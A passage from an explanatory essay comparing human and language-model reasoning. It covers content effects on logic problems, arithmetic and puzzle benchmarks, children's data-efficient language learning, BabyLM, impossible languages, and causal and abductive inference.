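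$$\Delta = \mathrm{LD}(p) - \mathrm{LD}(p \mid h \leftarrow h')$$

Here LD is how far the model's score for the right answer exceeds its score for the wrong one on problem $p$, $h$ is the head's normal activity, and $h'$ is its activity on the altered version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that LD is normally 4. If activity from the "South of" version reduces LD to 1, the effect is 3, and if activity from the "mountain" version reduces LD to 3.5, the effect is 0.5. A head with these effects responds mainly to the abstract relation. The researchers found such heads, as well as others that responded mainly to content.

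They next switched off the content-sensitive heads in gemma-4-12b, and its pattern of answers quickly became less human. Switching off the abstract heads reduced the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. The result also held across the 15 models they analysed this way. They conclude that these models resemble people because they match patterns.

This is good evidence about what makes the models' answers resemble people's, but weaker evidence about what makes the answers correct, which matters more for AGI. Removing the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy, and these heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows, so some of the lost resemblance may reflect general damage. The experiment also can't show which mechanism people use, because it didn't intervene on human brains.

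The two strongest models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, scored 90% and 87%, far above the human 71%. Their answers were less like people's because they avoided many of the mistakes people make. The evidence for a shared mechanism therefore comes from models of middling ability, and the researchers didn't examine how the two stronger ones worked. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that the stronger models are better pattern-matchers whose later training taught them what a task requires, but they might equally be applying rules more reliably. DeepSeek-R1 did still resemble people in writing longer reasoning on the problems that people found harder.

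Either way, Mitchell's contrast between smooth human ability and jagged machine ability looks too sharp, since people went from 79% to under 1% when coffee became stew. The study also weakens the argument that sensitivity to content keeps models from matching human reasoning, because people are sensitive to content too and the best models beat them. But it doesn't show that people lack rules. As Studdiford and Lupyan say, a person who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the mistake.

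### Altered arithmetic and long puzzles

Two studies from Apple became the standard evidence that language models only imitate reasoning. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In the problem that Mitchell cites, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and got 185. On problems like this, the accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview fell by 17.5 percentage points, and that of one small model fell by more than 65.

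Desi Ivanova and two colleagues replied that the altered problems tended to contain larger numbers, which are harder to calculate with, and that many of the differences on problems without irrelevant remarks were small enough to be due to chance. The effect of the irrelevant remarks is harder to dismiss. But the original study didn't test people for comparison, and irrelevant details mislead people too. Around 1980, French researchers told young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an age.

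The *GSM-Symbolic* results describe models from 2024. AI systems have since won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as the Yale Review article notes, so the paper can no longer be used to argue that language models are incapable of mathematical reasoning. But a high competition score doesn't show that a model ignores irrelevant remarks, so each new model needs a separate test for that.

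*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With $n$ discs, the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, or 31 for five discs and 1,023 for ten. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well with five discs and failed completely by about ten. They wrote less reasoning as the puzzles neared the size at which they failed, and including the correct procedure in the prompt didn't help.

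A system that follows the rule but occasionally slips would also collapse. If it gets each move right with probability $p$, it completes the puzzle with probability

$$p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p = 0.99$, that is 73% for five discs, 28% for seven and about 0.003% for ten. A person writing out 1,023 moves would probably slip somewhere too, and the Apple team didn't test any people. But occasional slips don't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write around 100 correct moves of the ten-disc puzzle, yet failed a river-crossing puzzle with an 11-move solution. A plausible reason is that the model was more familiar with the Tower of Hanoi, since solutions to it are common online.

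Alex Lawsen objected that some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models ran out of space to write their answers. The first objection is correct. The second holds for the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, where 32,767 moves at roughly ten tokens each would far exceed the 64,000-token limit, but a ten-disc solution needs only about 10,000 tokens. When Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests with solvable river crossings, a model handled more than 100 pairs of travellers. The Tower of Hanoi still caused trouble at about eight discs.

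In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues divided a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle into single moves and had repeated runs of a small language model vote on each one. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake. The researchers supplied the strategy, and an outside program kept track of the discs, as paper does for a person doing long multiplication. So a language model can apply a rule over a million times with this help, and the earlier collapse happened because the models could not sustain the procedure unaided. Current models with tools can avoid the problem by writing and running a short program that solves the puzzle.

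### What would separate a rule-user from a content-matcher

A useful test needs problems where applying the rule gives a different answer from following familiar content. The problems should be new to the models, and people and models should get the same instructions and the same chance to write things down. The two methods should then produce different patterns of mistakes.

| Change to the problem | Applying a rule | Matching content |
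|---|---|---|
| New subject, same form | Accuracy stays about the same. | Accuracy falls as the subject becomes less familiar. |
| Same subject, one detail that reverses the answer | The answer reverses. | The usual answer for that subject often remains. |
| More steps of the same kind | Accuracy falls gradually, as small slips add up. | Accuracy falls sharply once the problem stops resembling known ones. |

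A single success or failure fits either column, so researchers need to test all three changes on many problems. They may also find a mixture, as with 798, where people apply the rule but the number's appearance slows them down.

Adding the sentence "Ali leaves the stew on the table" could make the stew problem a good test for both people and models, because it removes the suggestion that Ali is about to heat the stew. If they then say "colder" about as often for stew as for coffee, their earlier answers came from a sensible reading of the story. If most still say "warmer", the familiar link between stew and stoves is overriding what the problem states.

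## How people learn from little data, and whether models can

People and models both seem to use some rules, but people appear to learn theirs from far less data. Chomsky and colleagues make this contrast central to their essay, and it holds up better than most of what they said about ChatGPT.

### The size of the gap

Children hear roughly 13,000 words a day, according to an estimate cited in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), which comes to about 47 million words by age ten. The amount varies a lot between families. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, which comes to 20 to 70 million by the same age.

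The flagship K2-Horizon model read 17 trillion tokens before it learned to be an assistant. English text has about three words for every four tokens, so the ratio is roughly

$$\frac{17\times10^{12}\times 0.75}{47\times10^{6}} \approx 270{,}000$$

With the wider range, the ratio of the model's training words to the words a person hears is between 180,000 and 640,000 to one. Older figures are smaller because older models were trained on less text. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person would need 92,000 years to learn language at ChatGPT's rate. At 13,000 words a day, a person would need about 2.7 million years to hear as many words as the K2-Horizon model was trained on.

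These ratios exaggerate the difference in efficiency, because the model also learned some law, chemistry and programming, which most ten-year-olds haven't learned. Adults are a fairer comparison. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), the psychologist Michael Frank estimates that a 20-year-old who reads a lot may have encountered 400 million words, which still leaves a gap of about 32,000 to one. He adds that some of the apparent gap may come from uneven testing.

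### The poverty of the stimulus

Long before language models, Chomsky argued that any finite collection of sentences fits an unlimited number of grammars, yet children who hear different sentences end up with much the same one. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, trace this "poverty of the stimulus" argument to a book he published in 1965.

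The standard example is the kind of question Johnsen used to test models. A child who hears "The dog is hungry" become "Is the dog hungry?" could conclude that the first "is" moves to the front, or that the main clause's "is" does. The two rules give different results for "The dog that is barking is hungry", where moving the first "is" produces the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?"

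In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got children aged three to five to ask questions like this. The children made many mistakes, but almost never the mistake of moving the first "is". If they had heard few sentences that could have taught them the difference, they must have favoured the rule based on phrases from the start. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language.

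Some linguists dispute how poor the stimulus is. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued in 2002 that the deciding sentences are not especially rare, and Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied that they are too rare in speech to children to teach them the rule. The bigger dispute is over whether children's bias towards phrases is specific to language. Every learner needs an inductive bias, which makes it prefer some generalisations over others before it has seen the data. But a bias towards phrases could come from something more general, such as a tendency to organise any sequence into parts within parts, which people also do with music and plans.

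### Two minutes of speech

Experiments with babies have supported both sides. In 1996 Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport played eight-month-olds two minutes of synthetic speech made of four nonsense words, including "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order. The voice was flat and never paused, so only the statistics showed where one word ended and the next began. The relevant quantity is the probability that one syllable follows another:

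$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\text{number of times } xy \text{ occurs}}{\text{number of times } x \text{ occurs}}$$

Within a word, the probability of the next syllable is 1, since "da" always follows "bi". At the end of a word it is about 1/3, because any of the three other words may come next. Afterwards the babies listened almost a second longer to strings that crossed a word boundary, such as "kupado", than to words, which suggests that those strings were less familiar. The babies had also heard those strings less often, but a follow-up in 1998 balanced the frequencies and got the same result.

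In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-olds can learn a pattern from two minutes of speech and recognize it in new syllables. Some babies heard three-syllable "sentences" with the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, such as "ga ti ti". The researchers then played both patterns using only new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe", and the babies listened longer to the pattern they hadn't heard before. They couldn't have told the patterns apart by learning which syllables follow which, because they hadn't heard "wo" or "fe" in the first part of the experiment. Marcus concluded that babies represent something like algebraic rules, with variables that any syllable can fill.

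Other researchers soon built networks that passed the test. One of these, by Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman, had first learned to judge whether two syllables were the same. It is a fair answer to the claim that networks can't pass the test, but it needed to be able to detect sameness before the two minutes began. The babies presumably did too, whether they were born with that ability or learned it in their first seven months.

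So babies track statistics and also find patterns that go beyond the sounds they heard. Both experiments cover a tiny part of what a child learns, and neither tests the kind of grammar Chomsky had in mind.

### Four numbers

Learning from a few examples can itself be statistical. Joshua Tenenbaum, who later helped write "Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People", showed this with a guessing game. People see examples of numbers from 1 to 100 that fit a computer program's hidden rule, then guess which other numbers fit it. Their guesses vary widely when they see only 16, but nearly all of them settle on powers of two when they see 16, 8, 2 and 64.

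All four numbers are also even, so logic alone can't rule out "even numbers". But if the computer picks its examples at random from the numbers that fit the rule, each particular number has a chance of one in however many numbers fit. For a rule $h$ that covers $|h|$ numbers, the probability of $n$ given examples is

$$P(\text{examples} \mid h) = \left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^{n}$$

There are 6 powers of two from 2 to 100, and 50 even numbers. The four examples therefore favour powers of two by (50/6)<sup>4</sup>, or about 4,800 to 1. After only one example the ratio is about 8 to 1. The ratio grows because each further example that is a power of two would be another coincidence if the numbers were random even numbers. Even someone who began by thinking "even numbers" ten times as likely should now prefer powers of two by about 480 to 1.

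The formula alone, however, would favour a rule that covers only 2, 8, 16 and 64 over powers of two by (6/4)<sup>4</sup>, or about 5 to 1, because that rule has four members instead of six. Nobody guesses it, because it seems absurd before any evidence comes in. There are 2<sup>100</sup> possible sets of numbers from 1 to 100, and a learner who treated them all as equally plausible would have no reason to expect 32 more than 31 or 87. People can learn from four examples because they seriously consider only a few of these sets.

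In this case the short list comes largely from school, but children also acquire such preferences much earlier. In a 2002 study, Linda Smith and colleagues spent several weeks teaching 17-month-olds names for groups of objects that shared a shape. The toddlers began to apply new names to objects of the same shape, and they also learned object names faster outside the laboratory. So earlier learning can supply the bias that makes later learning quick. The earlier learning needed a bias too, and the study doesn't explain where the first one came from, but it could be weak and general.

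### One character

Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum applied the same idea to handwriting in 2015. Their program treats a written character as the result of a procedure in which someone chooses a number of strokes, makes each one from small pen movements, and joins them together. From 30 alphabets, it learned which movements and ways of joining strokes are common. Given a single example of an unfamiliar character, it works out how someone probably drew it.

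In one test, people and programs saw one new character and had to pick out another person's drawing of it from 20 characters in the same alphabet. People got 4.5% wrong, one program got 3.3% wrong, and a standard image-recognition network got 13.5% wrong. Judges could barely tell that program's drawings of new characters from people's.

This is an impressive demonstration that a machine can learn from one example, and it supports Lake and Tenenbaum's view that models of how things come about make learning efficient. But the researchers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes. The people in the study had years of practice at reading and writing, so they too were adding one example to a lot of earlier data.

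### Why children speed up

Word learning suggests that children get better at using their experience as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed repeated reports by the parents of 1,841 children, aged 8 to 36 months, on which words their children said. He modelled a child's ability at age $t$ as

$$\theta(t) = \xi + \kappa \log(t/a_0) + \log H$$

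where $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age and $H$ is the number of waking hours in which words can accumulate. Ability minus the difficulty of a word gives the logarithm of the odds that the child says it. The important number is $\kappa$. If every hour of hearing speech were worth the same, $\kappa$ would be 1. Frank's estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3.

Suppose a child has a 10% chance of saying a certain word at 18 months. The chance at 24 months would be 13% with $\kappa$ at 1 and 70% with $\kappa$ at 10.6. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while an older child can hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and use it the next day.

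Frank then trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children and found $\kappa$ close to 1, meaning that their learning didn't speed up. He suggests that children's learning speeds up partly because their brains mature and partly because they use the words and grammar they already know to interpret new ones. His data can't separate these causes. The data also come from parents' reports of what children say, not what they understand, so some of the acceleration could reflect growing skill at speaking.

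### Models on a child's budget

In BabyLM, an annual contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules for the latest round, which added Dutch and Chinese. Models may go over the text about ten times, whereas a child hears most sentences once.

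A neural network can get most of the way to human accuracy on ordinary grammar after training on about as much language as a child hears. A common test presents pairs such as "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing", and counts how often a model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score about 90%. In a comparison by Bazin and colleagues, the best model scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) found that some entries matched the score of a Llama model with 70 billion weights that was trained on vastly more text.

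Models do worse on the constructions that matter to the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these constructions, and hardly better than chance on questions like the one about the barking dog. Training on 50 million words didn't help with those questions. *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023) describes networks trained on 8.5 million words of speech to children, which is near the low end of what American children hear by age three. The networks tended to follow rules based on word order, and so made the mistake that children almost never make.

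Making language models' training more like childhood has improved them surprisingly little. Models trained on 4.3 million words of speech to children did no better on the main grammar test than models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Ordering the text from simple to complex gave no consistent benefit. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of the entries that trained on pictures with text beat the organisers' own models, and none that learned from a larger model's feedback beat the best text-only entries.

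Bazin and colleagues conclude that language models have neither confirmed nor refuted the poverty of the stimulus, though Piantadosi and others have claimed a refutation. That seems right. The contest shows that current methods fall short with this much data. It is weaker evidence about untried methods, and most entrants had small budgets.

Some researchers try to give a network a better starting point by training it on many small tasks, an approach called meta-learning. Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths generated thousands of miniature artificial languages with patterns like those in human languages. They adjusted a network's initial weights until it could learn any of these languages from a few examples. The network could then learn new artificial languages from a handful of sentences, and it also learned from real speech to children slightly better than an ordinary network did. *Structural priors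 for data-efficient language learning* (2026), an entry in the latest BabyLM round, uses structured data for a similar purpose.

McCoy and Griffiths showed that a network can acquire a strong bias without anyone writing grammatical rules into it. But they chose the miniature languages, so the bias still came from people who knew what human languages are like. The small gain on real speech suggests that either these were not quite the right biases or the network also needs something else.

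### Languages that no child could learn

Chomsky and his co-authors said ChatGPT could learn humanly impossible languages as easily as human ones, as we'd expect of a network with no bias towards human languages. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, tested this by altering English text in several ways and training a separate GPT-2 model on each version. In one version, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular comes four words after the verb, so "She paints the old garden fence" becomes "She paint the old garden fence S". No known human language has a rule that counts words like this. GPT-2 learned this version less well than one with the marker right after the verb, and overall it had more trouble with the impossible languages than with English.

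Tim Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, objects that this was the wrong comparison. Linguists consider the counting rule impossible because real rules refer to phrases. The comparison language put the marker next to the verb, so its rule didn't refer to phrases either. A distant marker may just be harder for GPT-2 to learn than a near one. A fairer comparison would use a language that puts the marker after the object, however many words the object has.

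Another objection is that no learner, with or without a universal grammar, could predict the languages with random word order well, because a ten-word sentence can have 3,628,800 orders. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models easily learned several languages whose words were shuffled in a fixed way. On this view, even a few such successes show that the models don't learn as people do.

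Later experiments on more languages produced conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues tested 12 languages in 2025 and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real languages more easily than altered versions of them, though some altered languages were easier than some real ones. Later that year, Imry Ziv and colleagues tested a wider set of languages and alterations. In most cases, they found that a language and its impossible counterpart were equally easy to learn.

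The claim of *equal* ease is therefore too strong, but these models' biases are weak and only partly match ours. Almost all the evidence comes from GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. The human side of the comparison is also less certain than it sounds, because nobody can raise a child in an impossible language. In a 2003 brain-imaging study, adults learned some counting rules, but activity in Broca's area, a region important for language, rose only as they learned the rules of real languages.

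### Evolution, the senses and the prompt

People often explain the data gap by saying that evolution gave humans hundreds of millions of years of earlier training. Evolution could have passed on a good way of learning, but the human genome is too small to hold anything like a library. It has about 3.1 billion letters at two bits each, or under 800 megabytes, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain. The K2-Horizon text, at around four bytes per token, comes to 68 terabytes, nearly 90,000 times as much. An inherited way of learning would fit Chomsky's view that people start with useful biases, but those biases may or may not be specific to language.

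Others say children have far more data than a word count suggests, because they can see. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the eyes. That adds up to 1.15 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, more than the K2-Horizon text contains. But most of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk, usually with only modest delays.

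Visual experience clearly helps a learner work out what words refer to. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. When the network had to match a word to one of four pictures, it was right about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In Genetic Literacy Project's *Teaching AI to learn language like a human child* (2024), Lake says it seems "we can get more with just learning than commonly thought". The study tested words for things like balls and cribs, so it doesn't bear on how children learn to form questions.

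Once trained, models can also learn from very little data. Given a few examples of a new task in its prompt, a large model will often do the task without any change to its weights. In 2024, Google tested this with Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. It gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences in the prompt. The model then translated into Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had studied the same materials, though it did worse translating out of Kalamang. A later study by Seth Aycock and colleagues found that most of the benefit in tests of this kind came from the translated sentences, and little from the book's explanations of grammar. This is consistent with models relying more on examples than on stated rules.

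Learning within a prompt weakens the claim that models always need enormous amounts of data. But it doesn't explain how a child starts learning from little data, because models need a lot of training before they can learn this way. Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a network that support this ability develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which is 40 to 80 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. The child who learned "ibex" at the zoo also keeps the word, while a model loses what it learned from a prompt once the prompt is gone, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

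### A result that would settle it

Suppose a network with no built-in grammar were trained on 50 million words of ordinary family speech, with each sentence presented once. Suppose it then formed questions correctly from unfamiliar sentences like the one about the barking dog, and learned later words from fewer examples than earlier ones. Suppose also that a counting rule was harder for it to learn than a rule about phrases that spanned the same distance. These results would show that general learning is enough, and that Chomsky was wrong to infer a language-specific endowment from scarce data. The network's designers would have to show that they hadn't supplied the answer through earlier training on tasks with the structure of human language.

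Even if every network tried so far had failed to learn language without built-in grammar, that wouldn't prove that built-in grammar is necessary, because the next design might work. Better evidence for universal grammar would come from training two networks on the same speech, identical except that one has a constraint specific to language, and showing that only that one learns as children do.

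## Causes and explanations

Another supposed difference is that people learn from their data what causes what. Chomsky and colleagues said that a machine-learning program learns only which things go together. A mathematical theorem seems to support them, and a small table is enough to show the idea behind it.

### One table, two causes

Suppose a survey asks 100 adults whether they use a phone in bed and whether they sleep badly.

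| | Sleep badly | Sleep well |
|---|---|---|
| Use a phone in bed | 40 | 10 |
| Don't use one | 10 | 40 |

Perhaps phones disturb sleep. Half of these people take a phone to bed, and this raises their chance of sleeping badly from 20% to 80%. Or perhaps people who can't sleep reach for their phones. Half of the group sleeps badly anyway, and 80% of the bad sleepers pick up a phone, compared with 20% of the good ones. Both explanations produce exactly this table, so surveying a million people wouldn't show which is right.

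The stories differ about what would happen if someone took all the phones away. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes "do" for setting something by hand in this way:

$$P(\text{bad sleep} \mid do(\text{no phone})) = \begin{cases} 0.2 & \text{if phones disturb sleep} \\ 0.5 & \text{if bad sleep leads to phone use} \end{cases}$$

Something else, such as stress, could also cause both. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) mentions a well-known correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel prizes its people win. Wealth probably explains both.

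### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates them with medical examples. The first level includes what a doctor can infer about a disease from a symptom. The second includes whether an aspirin will cure my headache. The third includes whether it was the aspirin that cured my headache, because the answer depends on what would have happened if I hadn't taken it.

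An experiment can show how an action affects outcomes overall without showing what would have happened to a particular person otherwise. Suppose half the people who take aspirin for a headache in a trial recover within an hour, and so do half of those who don't take it. Aspirin might have no effect on anyone, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prolong everyone else's headache. The trial results would be the same in both cases. But someone who took aspirin and recovered would have recovered without it in the first case and not in the second.

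Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost any system of causes, data from one level aren't enough to answer every question at the next, however much data there is. Assumptions can fill the gap. For example, someone who knows that the people in the survey got their phones by lottery can rule out the explanation in which bad sleep comes first.

Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. Language models might seem to be such systems, because pretraining fits a network to text that it passively receives.

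That inference doesn't account for what the text is about. The sentence "when the researchers took the phones away, people slept better" reports an experiment. A model that reads it has observed only words, but those words contain information about what happens when someone intervenes. The theorem also applies to people. Most of us have never run an experiment on smoking, and we know that it causes cancer because somebody told us.

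### Causal parrots

Zečević and colleagues call this a "loop hole" in the theorem, but they don't think it gives models any real understanding of causes. In their example, a scientist can discover from measurements that air gets colder with altitude, while a model can repeat this from Wikipedia. They suggest that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the answer was in its training data. It would then be a "causal parrot" that repeats false causal claims as readily as true ones.

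If they are right, models should do badly with causes that nobody has written about. The researchers included some in their own tests. They told models that one imaginary thing causes another, using invented words such as "quab" and "blaong", and asked what followed. GPT-3 got none of the six questions right, but GPT-4 got all six. These questions are easy, though, and they test whether a model can apply causal claims in its prompt, not whether it can discover causes.

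Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested discovery more directly in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023). They asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by watching someone else do it. In one test, random causal links connected five quantities, A to E. An expert program changed each quantity in turn, observed the effects, and then chose the best way to raise one of the quantities. A network learned to imitate the expert without acting itself.

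In every training example, D had no effect on E, even indirectly. The network then acted in new systems where D had a strong effect on E. It found the link by carrying out its own experiments and earned close to the highest possible reward. Observation alone wasn't enough in the new systems.

They also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. In a text game, the player had to find out whether colour, shape or texture decided which object won, by altering objects and seeing the result. The prompt showed four games that were always decided by one of two features, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then solve games decided by the third feature, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

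So passive training doesn't rule out learning how to find causes. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental evidence for someone who only reads it. Their systems were small, however, and both the network and Chinchilla had seen examples of good experiments. The study doesn't show that a model could invent an experimental method that nobody had described.

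### From the wet lawn back to the rain

Unlike experiments, which go from causes to effects, abduction goes from an effect to a possible cause, as when someone sees a wet lawn and supposes that it rained. The philosopher Charles Peirce coined the term.

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman popularised a closely related idea, inference to the best explanation, which adds a comparison between possible explanations. Probability theory offers one way to make the comparison:

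$$P(\text{explanation} \mid \text{evidence}) \propto P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{explanation}) \times P(\text{explanation})$$

Suppose it rains on three nights in ten and a sprinkler runs on one night in ten, never on the same night, and either one wets the lawn. The wet lawn then favours rain by 3 to 1. But suppose the road outside is dry, and that it dries by morning after only one rainy night in twenty. Rain now gets 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 and the sprinkler gets 0.1, so the sprinkler is nearly seven times as likely. (In general, learning that one cause was present should make another less likely, and *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) reports that most models make this adjustment more strongly than people do.)

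Philosophers disagree about whether inference to the best explanation is just this calculation in everyday language. Either way, someone has to think of a burst water main before the calculation can include it.

### An abductive appearance

Floridi and colleagues hold that models only imitate human explanations, and describe them as having a stochastic core with an abductive appearance. In their example riddle, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside a spilt cup of coffee. A model may suggest that he slipped on the coffee, or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and then rate slipping as more plausible. If Bob in fact fainted because of diabetes, the model has no way to check.

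On this account, models can produce possible explanations but can't test them against reality. Larson made nearly the opposite complaint, that machines could not come up with such explanations.

Floridi and colleagues answer critics who think they give models too much credit. Some would say that models make no inferences at all, so comparing what they do to abduction is misleading. Floridi and colleagues reply that they mean only an analogy, but that the resemblance is systematic because models learn from human explanations. To the objection that models' answers are often incoherent, they reply that better models are incoherent less often. A more serious objection is that abduction needs an understanding of causes, which models lack. A model has no physical experience of causes, such as pushing a cup off a table and seeing it fall. Floridi and colleagues answer that models have absorbed many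 causal relations as associations between words, such as smoke and fire, and that this is often enough to imitate causal reasoning.

They also respond to critics who think they give models too little credit. They say a model that beats people on a reasoning test may be like a student who has seen many worked solutions and can solve another problem in the same format. The model may still fail when a problem has an unfamiliar twist that a person could adapt to. They argue that newer kinds of model don't escape this criticism, because GPT-5.1 still works by producing tokens and its hidden reasoning consists of more tokens. In their view, adding a separate engine for abduction would only confirm that the model couldn't do abduction alone, just as models use calculators because they are unreliable at arithmetic.

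These replies work best for a model that has only been pretrained. Floridi and colleagues say that new GPT versions have added nothing extraordinary apart from scale and broader training data. That leaves out reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had used to train o1 more than a year before their article appeared.

An agent repairing a program that crashes might guess that a date is in the wrong format. It changes that line, runs the program again and sees the same crash, so it drops the guess and tries another. During training, it earned rewards when guesses like these led to working programs. The agent is proposing a cause, intervening and using the result, which is the testing that Floridi and colleagues say models lack.

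The test run only shows whether the program still crashes. The agent has to think of the cause and interpret the result, much as a mechanic does with a voltmeter. They could answer that running the program is an outside tool, like a calculator, but a calculator does the arithmetic for the model.

Their argument is stronger where no such test is available, as with the fall of Rome, which an agent can't rerun. Rewarding correct final answers also doesn't ensure that the explanation a model writes is how it reached the answer. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the level of doing, but an agent learns only about the effects of actions it can take, so rewards for solving algebra problems won't teach it what aspirin does.

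### Blickets

Small children use their actions to find causes. In 2000 the psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on top of it. In a later study, preschoolers saw that one object started the machine and that another did nothing by itself. When both objects were on the machine, an experimenter asked the children to make it stop. They usually took off only the first object, although they had never seen anyone stop the machine that way.

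Other versions of the machine need two blickets at once to turn on. In 2014 Christopher Lucas, Gopnik and colleagues found that preschoolers learned this kind of rule from a demonstration better than adults did, as adults tended to assume that one blicket was enough. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), children who could explore for themselves took about 12 actions whether the machine needed one blicket or two.

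*Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) recounts that the early language models GPT-3 and Google's PaLM couldn't work out causes from observations alone. It adds that by 2025 models could usually find rules where any one cause is enough but, like adults, often missed rules where two causes are needed together.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and models choose their own tests. They were given four objects, some of which, called "nexioms", could start a machine. Any set of the objects might be nexioms, and the machine might need only one nexiom or all of them, which gives 2<sup>4</sup> × 2 = 32 possibilities. The table shows how often the adults and the models identified both the nexioms and the rule.

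| | Any one will do | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5-mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

The second rule is harder because testing objects one at a time never starts the machine. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models fell short of the best people, but they defined the best people as those who got everything right. GPT-5 did better than the average adult. When it succeeded on the harder rule, it needed about 10 tests, compared with about 11 for successful adults.

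Choosing their own tests helped people a lot. On the harder rule, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% succeeded. The mismatched results probably confused them, so this figure may exaggerate how much people need to see the results of their own tests.

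The study shows that a model from 2025 can find a simple hidden cause by experiment about as well as an adult when someone has picked out four objects and supplied a machine that gives a clear answer. It doesn't show that the model could find causes without that setup, as a toddler does in a kitchen.

### Orbits without gravity

Nobody can move a planet to see what happens. In 1609 Johannes Kepler published the discovery that planets move in ellipses, which allowed excellent predictions but didn't explain the motion. In 1687 Isaac Newton explained it with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

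$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The same law covers the Moon and a falling apple.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network would make the same step from orbits to forces. They trained a transformer, much smaller than a current language model, on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly. They then trained it briefly to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if the transformer was already using something like Newton's law.

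The forces it predicted were badly wrong. The researchers searched for a formula that matched these forces and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple similarity method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found Newton's law every time.

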